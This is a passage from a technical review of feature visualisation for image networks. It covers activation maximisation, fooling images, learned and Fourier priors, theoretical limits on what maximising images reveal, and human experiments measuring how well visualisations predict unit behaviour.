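In the networks trained on digits, some third-layer pictures looked like pseudo-digits. In those trained on photographs, some second-layer pictures showed gratings, and corners appeared in both the second and third layers. One of the two kinds of network could also generate images with a chosen unit switched on. For the digits, averages of these generated images nearly always had the shape of a digit, while the images made by maximising the unit's activation looked more like pieces of images. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the maximised images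 may describe the unit more accurately, because all the other units also contribute to a generated image.

With patches 20 pixels wide, the loop no longer converged to the same optimum from different starts. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on small patches and digits because those images are simple, but they hoped that convolutional networks would make it work for larger ones.

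Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet in 2013, using a network similar to AlexNet. They maximised a class score instead of a hidden unit's response, with a penalty on the squared length of the image. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

Simonyan and colleagues used the score before the softmax because a class's probability can rise without any new evidence for it. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, pushing the two lower scores down to 0 raises the first class's probability from 0.87 to 0.99, although its own score hasn't changed. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear. Olah and colleagues later had the same experience, but they mention another possible reason, that the softmax may make the optimisation harder.

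The class pictures showed several aspects of a class at once, often as copies of one fragment, such as a fox's ears, scattered over the image. The penalty on length only limits contrast, so the ears must come from the network. This is evidence that ear-like shapes raise the fox score, but not that any one unit detects ears, since the score depends on thousands of units.

### High scores for unrecognisable images

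An image can excite a unit strongly without being recognisable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by repeatedly making random changes and keeping a new version if AlexNet gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image. When the program changed pixels independently, the resulting images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median probability was only 22%, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes an image of static reached at least 99%.

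In another version, a small formula turned each pixel's coordinates into a colour, which makes symmetrical and repeating patterns likely. The median probability of the intended class reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, but people who didn't know the class still wouldn't have named it. The formula wasn't the cause, because visitors to a website had used the same kind of formula to breed recognisable objects by picking the images they liked. AlexNet classified many of those objects much as the visitors did.

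Someone who knows the class can often recognise part of the object in its synthesised image. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the procedure only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. The images contain recurrent discriminative patches, some of which happen to be nameable parts.

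Many of these pictures repeat one element dozens of times, which the formula encourages anyway. So Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and classified the images again. The network's confidence fell slightly for many of them, so the extra copies had raised the score. They take this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. They may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because a high score for an image unlike any photograph is weak evidence of how much the arrangement of parts matters within photographs.

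Gradient ascent produces static for a related reason. AlexNet's input consists of 154,587 numbers. Where the response is roughly linear, changing each number by an invisible amount in the direction that raises the response adds up to a large increase, and the resulting image looks like noise. Olah and colleagues add that pooling, and convolutions that move several pixels at a time, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which build up in the image.

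### Blur, and shapes that come from the penalty

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that adjusts the image after each step, so that the update becomes x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x). This allows adjustments that don't correspond to any penalty formula. In their method, r combines several operations. One shrinks all pixel values slightly, which has the same effect as a penalty on length. Others blur the image, or set pixels to zero if their values are small or if they contribute little to the response. Yosinski and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and chose the ones that gave the most interpretable pictures.

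Blurring suppresses static, but unlike a penalty on length, it can change the pattern. In the two-pixel case, adding a second penalty of 0.5(x₁ − x₂)², which discourages differences between neighbours, moves the best image from (3, −1) to about (1.67, 0.33). The second pixel is now brighter than average, although the unit responds less when that pixel is bright, so a viewer could wrongly infer that brightening it excites the unit. In larger images, blur also weakens real edges along with the noise, and fine parts such as whiskers or spokes are the most likely to be degraded. Setting weak pixels to zero gives the object a plain surround that has nothing to do with the unit, because a pixel value of zero stands for the average colour.

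With these methods, and with a program that displayed every unit's response to live webcam video, Yosinski and colleagues found units for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth layers of a close copy of AlexNet, although ImageNet has no class for faces or text. One fifth-layer unit responded to the faces of people, cats and lions. Another unit's gallery of nine photographs showed dogs' faces, but its synthesised pictures also contained something like flowers, and the unit did respond to flowers on a blanket in a test image. Neither the nine photographs nor their deconvnet projections showed any sign of this response. This is only one unit, but it shows the value of a method that can reveal responses the others miss.

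Mahendran and Vedaldi used similar priors to answer a different question. In feature inversion, the target is the whole set of values that a layer gives for a particular photograph x₀, and the program looks for an image that reproduces them:

x* = argmin_x [‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x)].

Here Φ(x) is the list of all values in the layer, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists. Their prior included total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Images reconstructed from AlexNet's convolutional layers still resembled the photograph, though they became blurrier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts similar to those in the photograph but in a different arrangement. A prior that only compares neighbouring pixels can't produce a beak or an eye, so this is good evidence that the late layers keep information about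 parts but lose information about where they belong. The method uses all the units in a layer together, so it doesn't show what any single unit responds to.

### Learned generators and several pictures per unit

In 2016 Anh Nguyen and colleagues replaced these simple priors with a learned one, a generator network, which turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The program adjusts the code z, rather than the pixels, to maximise the unit's activation a(G(z)), where G(z) is the generated image. It therefore tries only images the generator can produce, and the results look almost like photographs.

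The realism makes the pictures harder to interpret. Suppose a unit responds only to eyes. A generator trained on photographs will probably draw the rest of the face too, since eyes rarely appear without one, and the unit will look like a face detector. Olah and colleagues warn that with such a strong prior it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the generator. Nguyen's group reported that one generator also worked well for networks trained on other image collections, so it isn't limited to the classes it was trained on. But that result doesn't establish whether the unit or the generator is responsible for the outline of a particular face. One could test this by covering everything except the eyes in the generated picture and checking whether the unit's response falls.

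In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune dealt with units that respond to several kinds of image. A "grocery store" unit, for example, has to respond to both shopfronts and rows of vegetables, and a single run of the loop can mix the two into an incoherent picture. They grouped similar training images within a class, averaged each group, and started a separate run from each blurry average. As in the case with best images at (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the starting point determines which optimum the loop reaches. Olah and colleagues judge that the approach had limited success.

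The runs began with heavily smoothed images, so that one large object could form, and later restricted the changes to the centre of the image. This produced far fewer duplicated fragments. The same network can therefore produce scattered ears or one centred animal, depending on how the researcher runs the optimisation, which makes either picture weaker evidence of whether the network is sensitive to how parts fit together.

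### Waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues produced clear images that excite units in GoogLeNet, an early version of the Inception network, without using a generator. They described each image as a sum of waves, as in a Fourier transform, and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels. Broad waves represent gradual changes in brightness, and narrow waves represent fine detail. Broad waves are much stronger in photographs, so Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to match, which makes each step change large shapes much more than fine detail. They also recombined red, green and blue into three colour components that vary independently in photographs.

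In principle, the program can still reach every image, and the optima are the same as before. But the loop stops at one of many local optima, and which one partly depends on the route. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. The pictures kept improving with many more steps, which suggests that the search is just slow. On the other hand, the new description seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other rule switched off.

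Before each of the 2,560 steps, they also shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Static that excites a unit only when every pixel lines up exactly loses its effect under such changes, but a snout remains recognisable. Moving the image seems less likely than blur or a generator to introduce shapes of its own, because it only requires the unit to respond to a pattern in slightly different positions.

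Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of this work, shows pictures that progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The most instructive results came from a diversity term, which makes the program produce several different pictures that excite the same unit. For each picture, the program calculates a table G with entries G_ij = Σ a_i a_j, summed over all positions, which measures how strongly units i and j in the layer respond at the same places. The diversity term penalises pictures whose tables are similar.

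Without the diversity term, the picture for one unit showed two eyes and curves like the top of a dog's head. With the term, some of the pictures had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. The unit mostly detected the texture of fur rather than a part of the head. Photographs that excited the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to several kinds of ball. Pictures for a third showed cats, foxes and car bodies, which are hard to describe as a single part. Olah's group later used pictures of this kind to argue that a car detector in the same network draws on detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

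The diversity term can also mislead. It sometimes adds unrelated things, such as stray eyes, to make the pictures differ, so checking them against photographs matters. Later researchers tested with volunteers whether such pictures help people predict a unit's responses.

In 2023, Fel and colleagues fixed more of the image in advance with MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation). A wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. MACO holds the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and adjusts only the phases. Phases determine where waves line up to form edges, so the edges and shapes in a MACO picture depend on the unit, while the overall balance between coarse and fine detail comes from the fixed magnitudes. Natural magnitudes are not enough to make a picture look natural, since with random phases they give something like a cloudy sky, with no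 objects in it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) therefore overstates the effect of MACO's constraint when it says that it keeps the picture within the distribution of natural images.

### Transformers and sparse features

Activation maximisation needs only a gradient, so it works on vision transformers and avoids the difficulties that pooling switches and ReLU rules cause for the deconvnet. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the wave-based method to three convolutional networks and the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16. For a transformer unit, they combined the values of one channel over all tokens, much as Olah and colleagues had used a whole feature map.

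All four networks gave recognisable class pictures, such as red and black spots for "ladybug". Deep units in MobileNet, a small convolutional network, gave textures resembling fur and eyes. The transformer's class pictures were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries. In its first five layers, Zhu and Cangelosi saw dots and stripes, then increasingly complex patterns that extended over the whole image. They attribute the difference to attention, which combines information from across the image. But they compared the pictures by eye, and the settings had long been used on convolutional networks. The diffuse pictures might mean that the transformer's channels don't respond to compact parts, or that the method works less well on them.

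Some researchers now maximise the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single channels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. To test whether this helps, Yamauchi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found the six channels or SAE features that contributed most to the network's prediction for each one. They then used MACO to make a picture that excited all six, and gave it to the same network. The table gives the share of pictures that the network put in the same class as the original photograph. The DINO networks first learned from unlabelled images.

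| Network | Channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The SAE greatly improves the result for the transformers but makes it somewhat worse for the convolutional networks. Yamauchi and colleagues explain that transformers mix several kinds of information in each channel, and that the SAE separates them. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they measure only whether the network recognises the picture, and AlexNet "recognised" static with 99% confidence. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that a person would see the relevant part. The SAE also works on the network's final summary of the whole image, where a feature is as likely to represent a class as a part.

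In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, and found a single dominant feature for each class. When he maximised the "golf ball" feature, the noise turned into circles and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface. Weaker features responded to the ball's texture or to pieces of the golf club, but he identified these with maps drawn over a photograph. He also used such maps, rather than synthesised images, for his vision transformer.

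### The strongest response and the clearest picture

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used the method on a model of the human brain's responses. TRIBE v2 predicts activity in a brain scan from the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a video transformer with 40 layers. For each of seven brain regions, they looked for still images that raised the predicted activity there above the average for the rest of the cortex. They avoided image generators because one that can produce faces could add a face to the picture regardless of what the region responds to.

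One of the regions was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. All five runs for it produced parts of faces, such as eyes, the ridge of a nose or the outline of a jaw, in different arrangements. The best image reached a predicted activity of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face tested. An image that scores so far above a real face exaggerates what typically excites the region. Allowing colour raised the predicted activity only to 0.343, but added a fine pink and green texture on top of the face.

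The run with the highest activity didn't clearly produce the most face-like image. Bladon and Bent state openly that they replaced one of the five results in their figure with the clearest face the method had ever produced. They recommend inspecting several runs to choose representative pictures, instead of taking the one with the strongest response. This is fairly safe for the face area, because neuroscientists already knew what the region prefers. But when nobody knows what a unit prefers, the clearest picture may just be the one that best matches what the researcher hoped to see.

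## How well a visualisation predicts a unit's behaviour

Someone who understands a unit from its visualisation should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to a new photograph. If the visualisation suggests a wheel detector, they should expect a strong response to a bicycle and a weak one to a cat. Testing these predictions doesn't require judging how natural or attractive the visualisation looks, so researchers can use the test to compare synthesised images with plain galleries of photographs.

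Some researchers have worked out how well a viewer could in principle predict a unit's behaviour from a visualisation, and others have tested how well people do it. Prediction looks less reliable in theory than in the experiments, mainly because the theory covers every function a unit might compute, while the experiments use only units from trained networks.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

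A unit's response is a single number computed from all the pixel values of an image. Activation maximisation looks for the image that makes this number largest, and the same procedure in reverse looks for the image that makes it smallest. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much someone who knows both images and the unit's response to each can infer about its response to any other image.

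A unit whose input is a single pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1, might compute either x or x¹⁰. Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so even a perfect visualisation is identical for the two. At x = 0.8, however, the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.11. If a viewer knows only that the unit computes one of the two, the safest guess is halfway between, about 0.45, which is wrong by about 0.35 in either case.

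If a unit's responses range from f_min to f_max, a viewer can guess (f_max + f_min)/2 for every image, without looking at the pictures, and never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule for turning the two extremes into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule and any unit, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

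The proof uses two simple functions, both with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 one function gives 0 and the other gives 1, so any guess for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the viewer can't tell whether the response there is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum. (The flat stretches leave ties for the extreme points, but a very slight tilt removes them.) A network can compute either function with a single ReLU, the first as ReLU(2x − 1) and the second as 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x), so knowing that the function belongs to a neural network doesn't help the viewer.

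Knowing more about the function sometimes helps. In the table, "no" means that the extremes guarantee nothing useful, though a viewer may still guess right.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict the response, at least approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way | No | No |
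| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex, so it curves only upwards | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two classes avoid the problem completely, and no unit in an image network belongs to either in any interesting way. The limit on slope is more relevant. If the viewer knows that the slope never exceeds 1, x is the only function that can climb from 0 to 1 over this interval. This rules out x¹⁰, whose slope reaches 10. If the limit is 2, both functions from the proof are possible again, and the viewer again has to guess halfway. Convexity also helps a little, lowering the error that Geirhos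 and colleagues can force on the viewer from a half to a quarter of the range.

When a unit computes a weighted sum of several inputs, the images it responds to most and least strongly don't predict its other responses, because pixels can't go beyond black or white. Suppose a unit sees two pixels and gives its highest response, 1, to (1, 0) and its lowest, 0, to (0, 1). Its response could be the first pixel's value or 1 minus the second pixel's value, which would be 1 and 0 respectively for the image (1, 1). A penalty on the image's length can remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example with weights (3, −1), the penalty made the search end at an image equal to the weights, and a viewer who has the weights can predict every response up to a constant. Geirhos and colleagues mention this solution, but it works only for linear units, and a deep unit's weights change from image to image.

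The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues describe the worst case. For every function a viewer reads correctly, there is another of the same kind that the viewer would misread, but training may rarely produce it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce, and they leave open how often it does. Viewers might also assume that a unit that responds to one dog's face will respond to another's, and if trained units usually behave that way, viewers will usually be right. The theorems show that this success has to depend on how trained units behave, since the pictures alone can't guarantee it.

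The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. Two functions can share the ten photographs that activate them most and still give different outputs for similar photographs, so a gallery of top-activating images doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's behaviour.

### A synthetic cat's route through the network

Geirhos and colleagues also tested the reliability of visualisations in an ordinary trained network, GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1. If a synthetic image for "cat" raises the cat score because it contains paws and whiskers, it should activate mostly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They used units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class.

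For each layer, the analysis compared the complete list of values from one image with the list from another, using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The correlation is 1 when two images put a layer's values in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Two photographs of cats never match perfectly, so the researchers rescaled the results. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. In an invented example, if the correlation were 0.30 for two cats and 0.20 for a cat and an aeroplane, a correlation of 0.22 between a synthetic cat and real ones would become 0.2 on this scale.

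The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic image for a class was no more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of other classes were. The calculation used ten randomly chosen classes, ten synthetic images for each, and only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing all the photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

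A mismatch in the earliest layers may not matter much, since a drawing of a cat can be clear even if its edges and colours differ from those in a photograph. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because Olah and colleagues had found detectors for object parts there.

Synthetic images might fail the check because they are unlike anything the network was trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with baselines from two other sets of photographs, one showing new examples of the ImageNet classes and the other showing only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, the network's responses to photographs of the same unfamiliar thing were still much more alike than its responses to synthetic images and photographs of the same class. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthetic images may differ from the training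 images much more than any photograph does.

The measurements by Geirhos and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their lists contain every unit's value at every position (the first layer's has 802,816 entries, from 64 units at 112 by 112 positions), so both the contents and the layout of an image affect its score. Synthetic images often have copies of a fragment, such as a paw, scattered over the whole frame. Such an image could get a low score in a middle layer even if its paws excite the same units as real paws. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, but most have an object near the middle and a background around it.

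The check also provides little evidence about the part-like units in the middle of a network, because it did not include them. Producing a picture for a last-layer unit involves every layer, whereas producing one for a fourth-layer unit involves only a few. Passing the check would also be weak evidence that a picture shows what a unit responds to. If every cow in the training data stood on grass and a unit responded only to the grass, a realistic synthetic cow on grass would pass, even though the unit was not responding to the cow.

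Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can edit a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy. The visualisations are therefore poor evidence when the network's supplier has a reason to mislead.

### People choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people the prediction test for units in the middle of GoogLeNet. Each participant saw nine images on one side of the screen that excite a unit strongly, and nine on the other side that excite it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from the 110 that excite the unit most in a set of 50,000 and one from the 20 that excite it least. The participant had to pick the photograph that excites the unit more, so guessing would be right 50%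 of the time.

Some trials used synthetic reference images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, and others used photographs. Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 people, 45 units) | Nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
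| Second (23 people, 80 units) | Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second (23 people, 80 units) | One strong | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, because participants without reference images answered correctly close to 50% of the time. Photographs helped more in every arrangement. In the first experiment, participants also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very sure of their answers. The score for synthetic images fell by ten points between two experiments with the same arrangement, while the score for photographs barely changed, so the 82% depends a good deal on which units and people were tested.

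Critics of visualisation had often suspected that researchers publish pictures of unusually clear units. The first experiment included nine units that the researchers had picked because their pictures were easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant. In the second experiment, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

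When Borowski and colleagues looked at individual units, the easy ones seemed to have clear object parts or shapes in their reference images. The difficult ones had very varied images, or patterns without a name. This fits the idea that part detectors are the most readable units, but the observation rests on the researchers' own impression of the images. They also report that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer.

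Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test is appropriate because people want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That seems fair as a test of prediction, but a person can predict correctly for the wrong reason. If all the photographs that excite a fin detector show blue water, a participant can pick the test image with blue water and never notice the fins. Synthetic images were supposed to be better at preventing this mistake, and Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

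In 2021 Zimmermann, Borowski and others tested that claim with a different task. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, the participant sees the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different place each time, and judges which version the unit responds to more strongly. Both versions contain blue water, so participants can no longer use the water to choose between them. Someone who understands that the unit responds to fins should choose the version where the fin is visible. In a passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, the researchers report no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives. This result is more serious for synthetic images than losing to photographs by ten points, because it concerns the advantage their inventors had claimed for them.

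Developers of newer visualisation methods have since used the covering task to compare their pictures with older ones. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a study on three networks that compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' method and with no visualisation, and *VITAL* (2025) includes a similar survey. The MACO study used units from the output layer, each of which stands for a class, so it can't show whether people would recognise a part detector in an earlier layer.

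### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet is small and old, and there was some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret. With more units, there is less need for one unit to represent several features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they use more familiar features.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers in the two-choice task, which covered 767 units with about 30 people for each.

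With photographs as reference images, people correctly predicted a unit's behaviour about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. No network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. Units in the newest designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, were slightly harder to predict, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

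Synthetic images were less useful than photographs for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two, and tended to be less useful for more accurate networks. This may be partly because researchers had refined the method for making them on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network, but couldn't redo every choice. They made no synthetic images for the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

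Synthetic images did less poorly for one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to an image chosen to cause a wrong answer. Its synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs were still far better. The theorems may explain this, because a network that resists such changes tends to have a smaller maximum slope, and knowing a limit on the slope is one of the few things that make the extremes informative. The synthetic images might also have helped more because they contained less static, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it.

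Geirhos and colleagues looked for a more direct link using people's scores for 84 GoogLeNet units. If simple functions are easier to interpret, units that behave almost linearly should have higher scores. They started from the photographs that excited each unit most, increased the response further by gradient ascent, and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps, which is zero for a linear unit. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps did have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. But the correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure of linearity showed no relation to the scores, so they treat the result as preliminary.

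A score of about 80% also makes all these networks seem easier to interpret than they are, because participants were choosing between photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" when the task is harder. In practice, people usually want to know about images in the middle of the range, and choosing between a bicycle and a bowl of soup doesn't prepare them to predict whether a supposed wheel detector will respond to a half-hidden bus wheel.

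### Right answers without knowing the feature

The weak images on the screen make the task easier in another way. If they all show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, the participant can work out that the other photograph is the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' study said that the weak images were important to their decisions.

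In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking (about 25,000th of 50,000). These photographs give almost no information about what excites the unit, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

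The two networks therefore have different baselines, so comparing their raw scores is misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues had found 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score is 27 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The reversal shows that a difference of three points means little, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to interpret. Subtracting the baseline assumes that elimination adds the same amount when the strong images are informative, but participants who can see what a unit responds to may not bother with elimination.

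Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by the unit's value before the ReLU, where it can be negative. The ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the rest of the network receives the same input whether the value was strongly or slightly negative. Participants who use the weak images to find the answer may therefore be relying on differences that the ReLU removes.

### Replacing the participants with a program

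Testing visualisations on people is slow. Even with 1,900 workers, Zimmermann and colleagues could cover only about 84 of the thousands of units in each network. They published the workers' answers partly so that others could develop automatic measures and check them against human responses.

In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel produced such a measure, which Colin and colleagues summarise. It replaces the participant's judgement with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people and does the two-choice task by comparing each test photograph with the reference images. Its scores correlate with people's and suggest that networks differ mainly in how many extremely unreadable units they have. Averages over a small sample of units could easily miss this difference.

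The measure makes it practical to score every unit in a network, but it can only be as good as the task it imitates. A program that compares images can use the corn in the weak photographs just as a person can. A high score also means only that the images that excite the unit look alike, which would be true of both a fin detector and a detector for blue water, so the score doesn't identify what the unit detects.

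### Vision transformers in 2026

Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. They studied the features of sparse autoencoders trained on each network's final representation, rather than single channels. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic MACO image, nine photographs that excite the feature strongly, and heat maps showing where it responds in those photographs. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the feature would respond. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence. The analysis used about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

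A click scores high if it lands on one of the hotter pixels in the new photograph's heat map. To put all features on one scale, Colin and colleagues set the score to 50% for a pixel with average heat. Suppose the average falls at the 70th percentile because most of the photograph is cold, and the participant clicks on a pixel at the 85th. That pixel is halfway from the 70th percentile to the 100th, so the click scores 75%.

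The heat maps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the photograph and records how the feature's response changes. Since a heat map is only an estimate, the researchers also scored the same clicks with maps from a second method, HSIC. The table gives the median scores under RISE, the scores under HSIC, and the participants' average confidence in their written descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5.

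| Network | Training data | Click score (RISE) | Click score (HSIC) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Images with class labels | 86.0% | 73.8% | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Images with class labels | 80.3% | 69.2% | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7% | 72.2% | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6% | 72.4% | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4% | 57.8% | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0% | 64.9% | 3.68 |

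People could locate the features of all six networks better than chance. The network trained on class labels did best among those of similar size, and Colin and colleagues emphasise that the four more general networks were all harder to read. The order at the top is less certain than they suggest, because ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points with RISE to 1.4 with HSIC. The networks trained on labels also did better in the written description task. Neither task showed a significant link between how readable a network was and how well it classified or segmented images, though six networks are too few to rule out a moderate one. This agrees with what Zimmermann and colleagues found for older networks.

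People described DINOv2's features most confidently but were worst at locating them. A viewer's sense of understanding a feature is evidently unreliable, even when a synthetic image, photographs and heat maps are shown together.

The best predictor of a feature's readability was the compactness of its response. Colin and colleagues measured this with an index that is 0 when a heat map is uniform and 1 when all the heat is on a single pixel. For a map of four pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. Across the six networks, the average index had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score. A compact response directs the viewer to something specific, such as a part of an object or a patch of texture. When the response covers half the photograph, the viewer has to guess what its regions have in common. If this holds for more networks, the features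 that people can read most easily are also the ones most likely to look like parts, which makes them a biased sample of what a network has learned.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

People who use synthetic images rarely claim that the images are sufficient on their own. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues criticise the method but call the images useful for exploring a network. They advise against using the images to confirm a claim about the network, and recommend always looking at photographs from the dataset too.

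A synthetic image can be a poor predictor on average but still occasionally suggest an unexpected response that the gallery doesn't show, as the flowers did for Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face unit. The average scores in the two-choice task don't capture this benefit, because the test photographs come from the extremes of a unit's activation, where the gallery is already a good guide.

This defence is reasonable, but if a picture only suggests a hypothesis, then a synthetic image with spokes and a rim, captioned "wheel detector", is no evidence for the label until someone has tested the unit on other images. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly are not enough for this test, which also needs ordinary photographs with the wheels marked.

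## Comparing units with labelled object parts

PASCAL-Part is a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects, such as a bicycle's wheels or a cat's ears. Researchers can use these outlines to check which of the marked wheels a unit responds to and which it misses, and to count its responses to things that aren't wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the outlines to count the parts that AlexNet's units detect. A year later, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a method called Network Dissection to compare units with a much longer list of labels. The totals from the two projects are very different, mostly because they count different things.

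### Turning a unit into a part detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a box around each outlined part. They simplified the list of parts by merging some into one class, such as a car's front and back wheels, and dropping those that were tiny or had very few examples. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, with a cat's head and a cow's head counted as separate parts.

Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to find 20 kinds of object in photographs. They cropped each photograph to the box marked around one object, plus a little background, and stretched the crop to the network's input size. For "cow head", they looked only at crops of cows.

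Every peak in a unit's feature map, however weak, becomes a detection. The detection's score is the value at the peak, and its box is at first the unit's whole receptive field.

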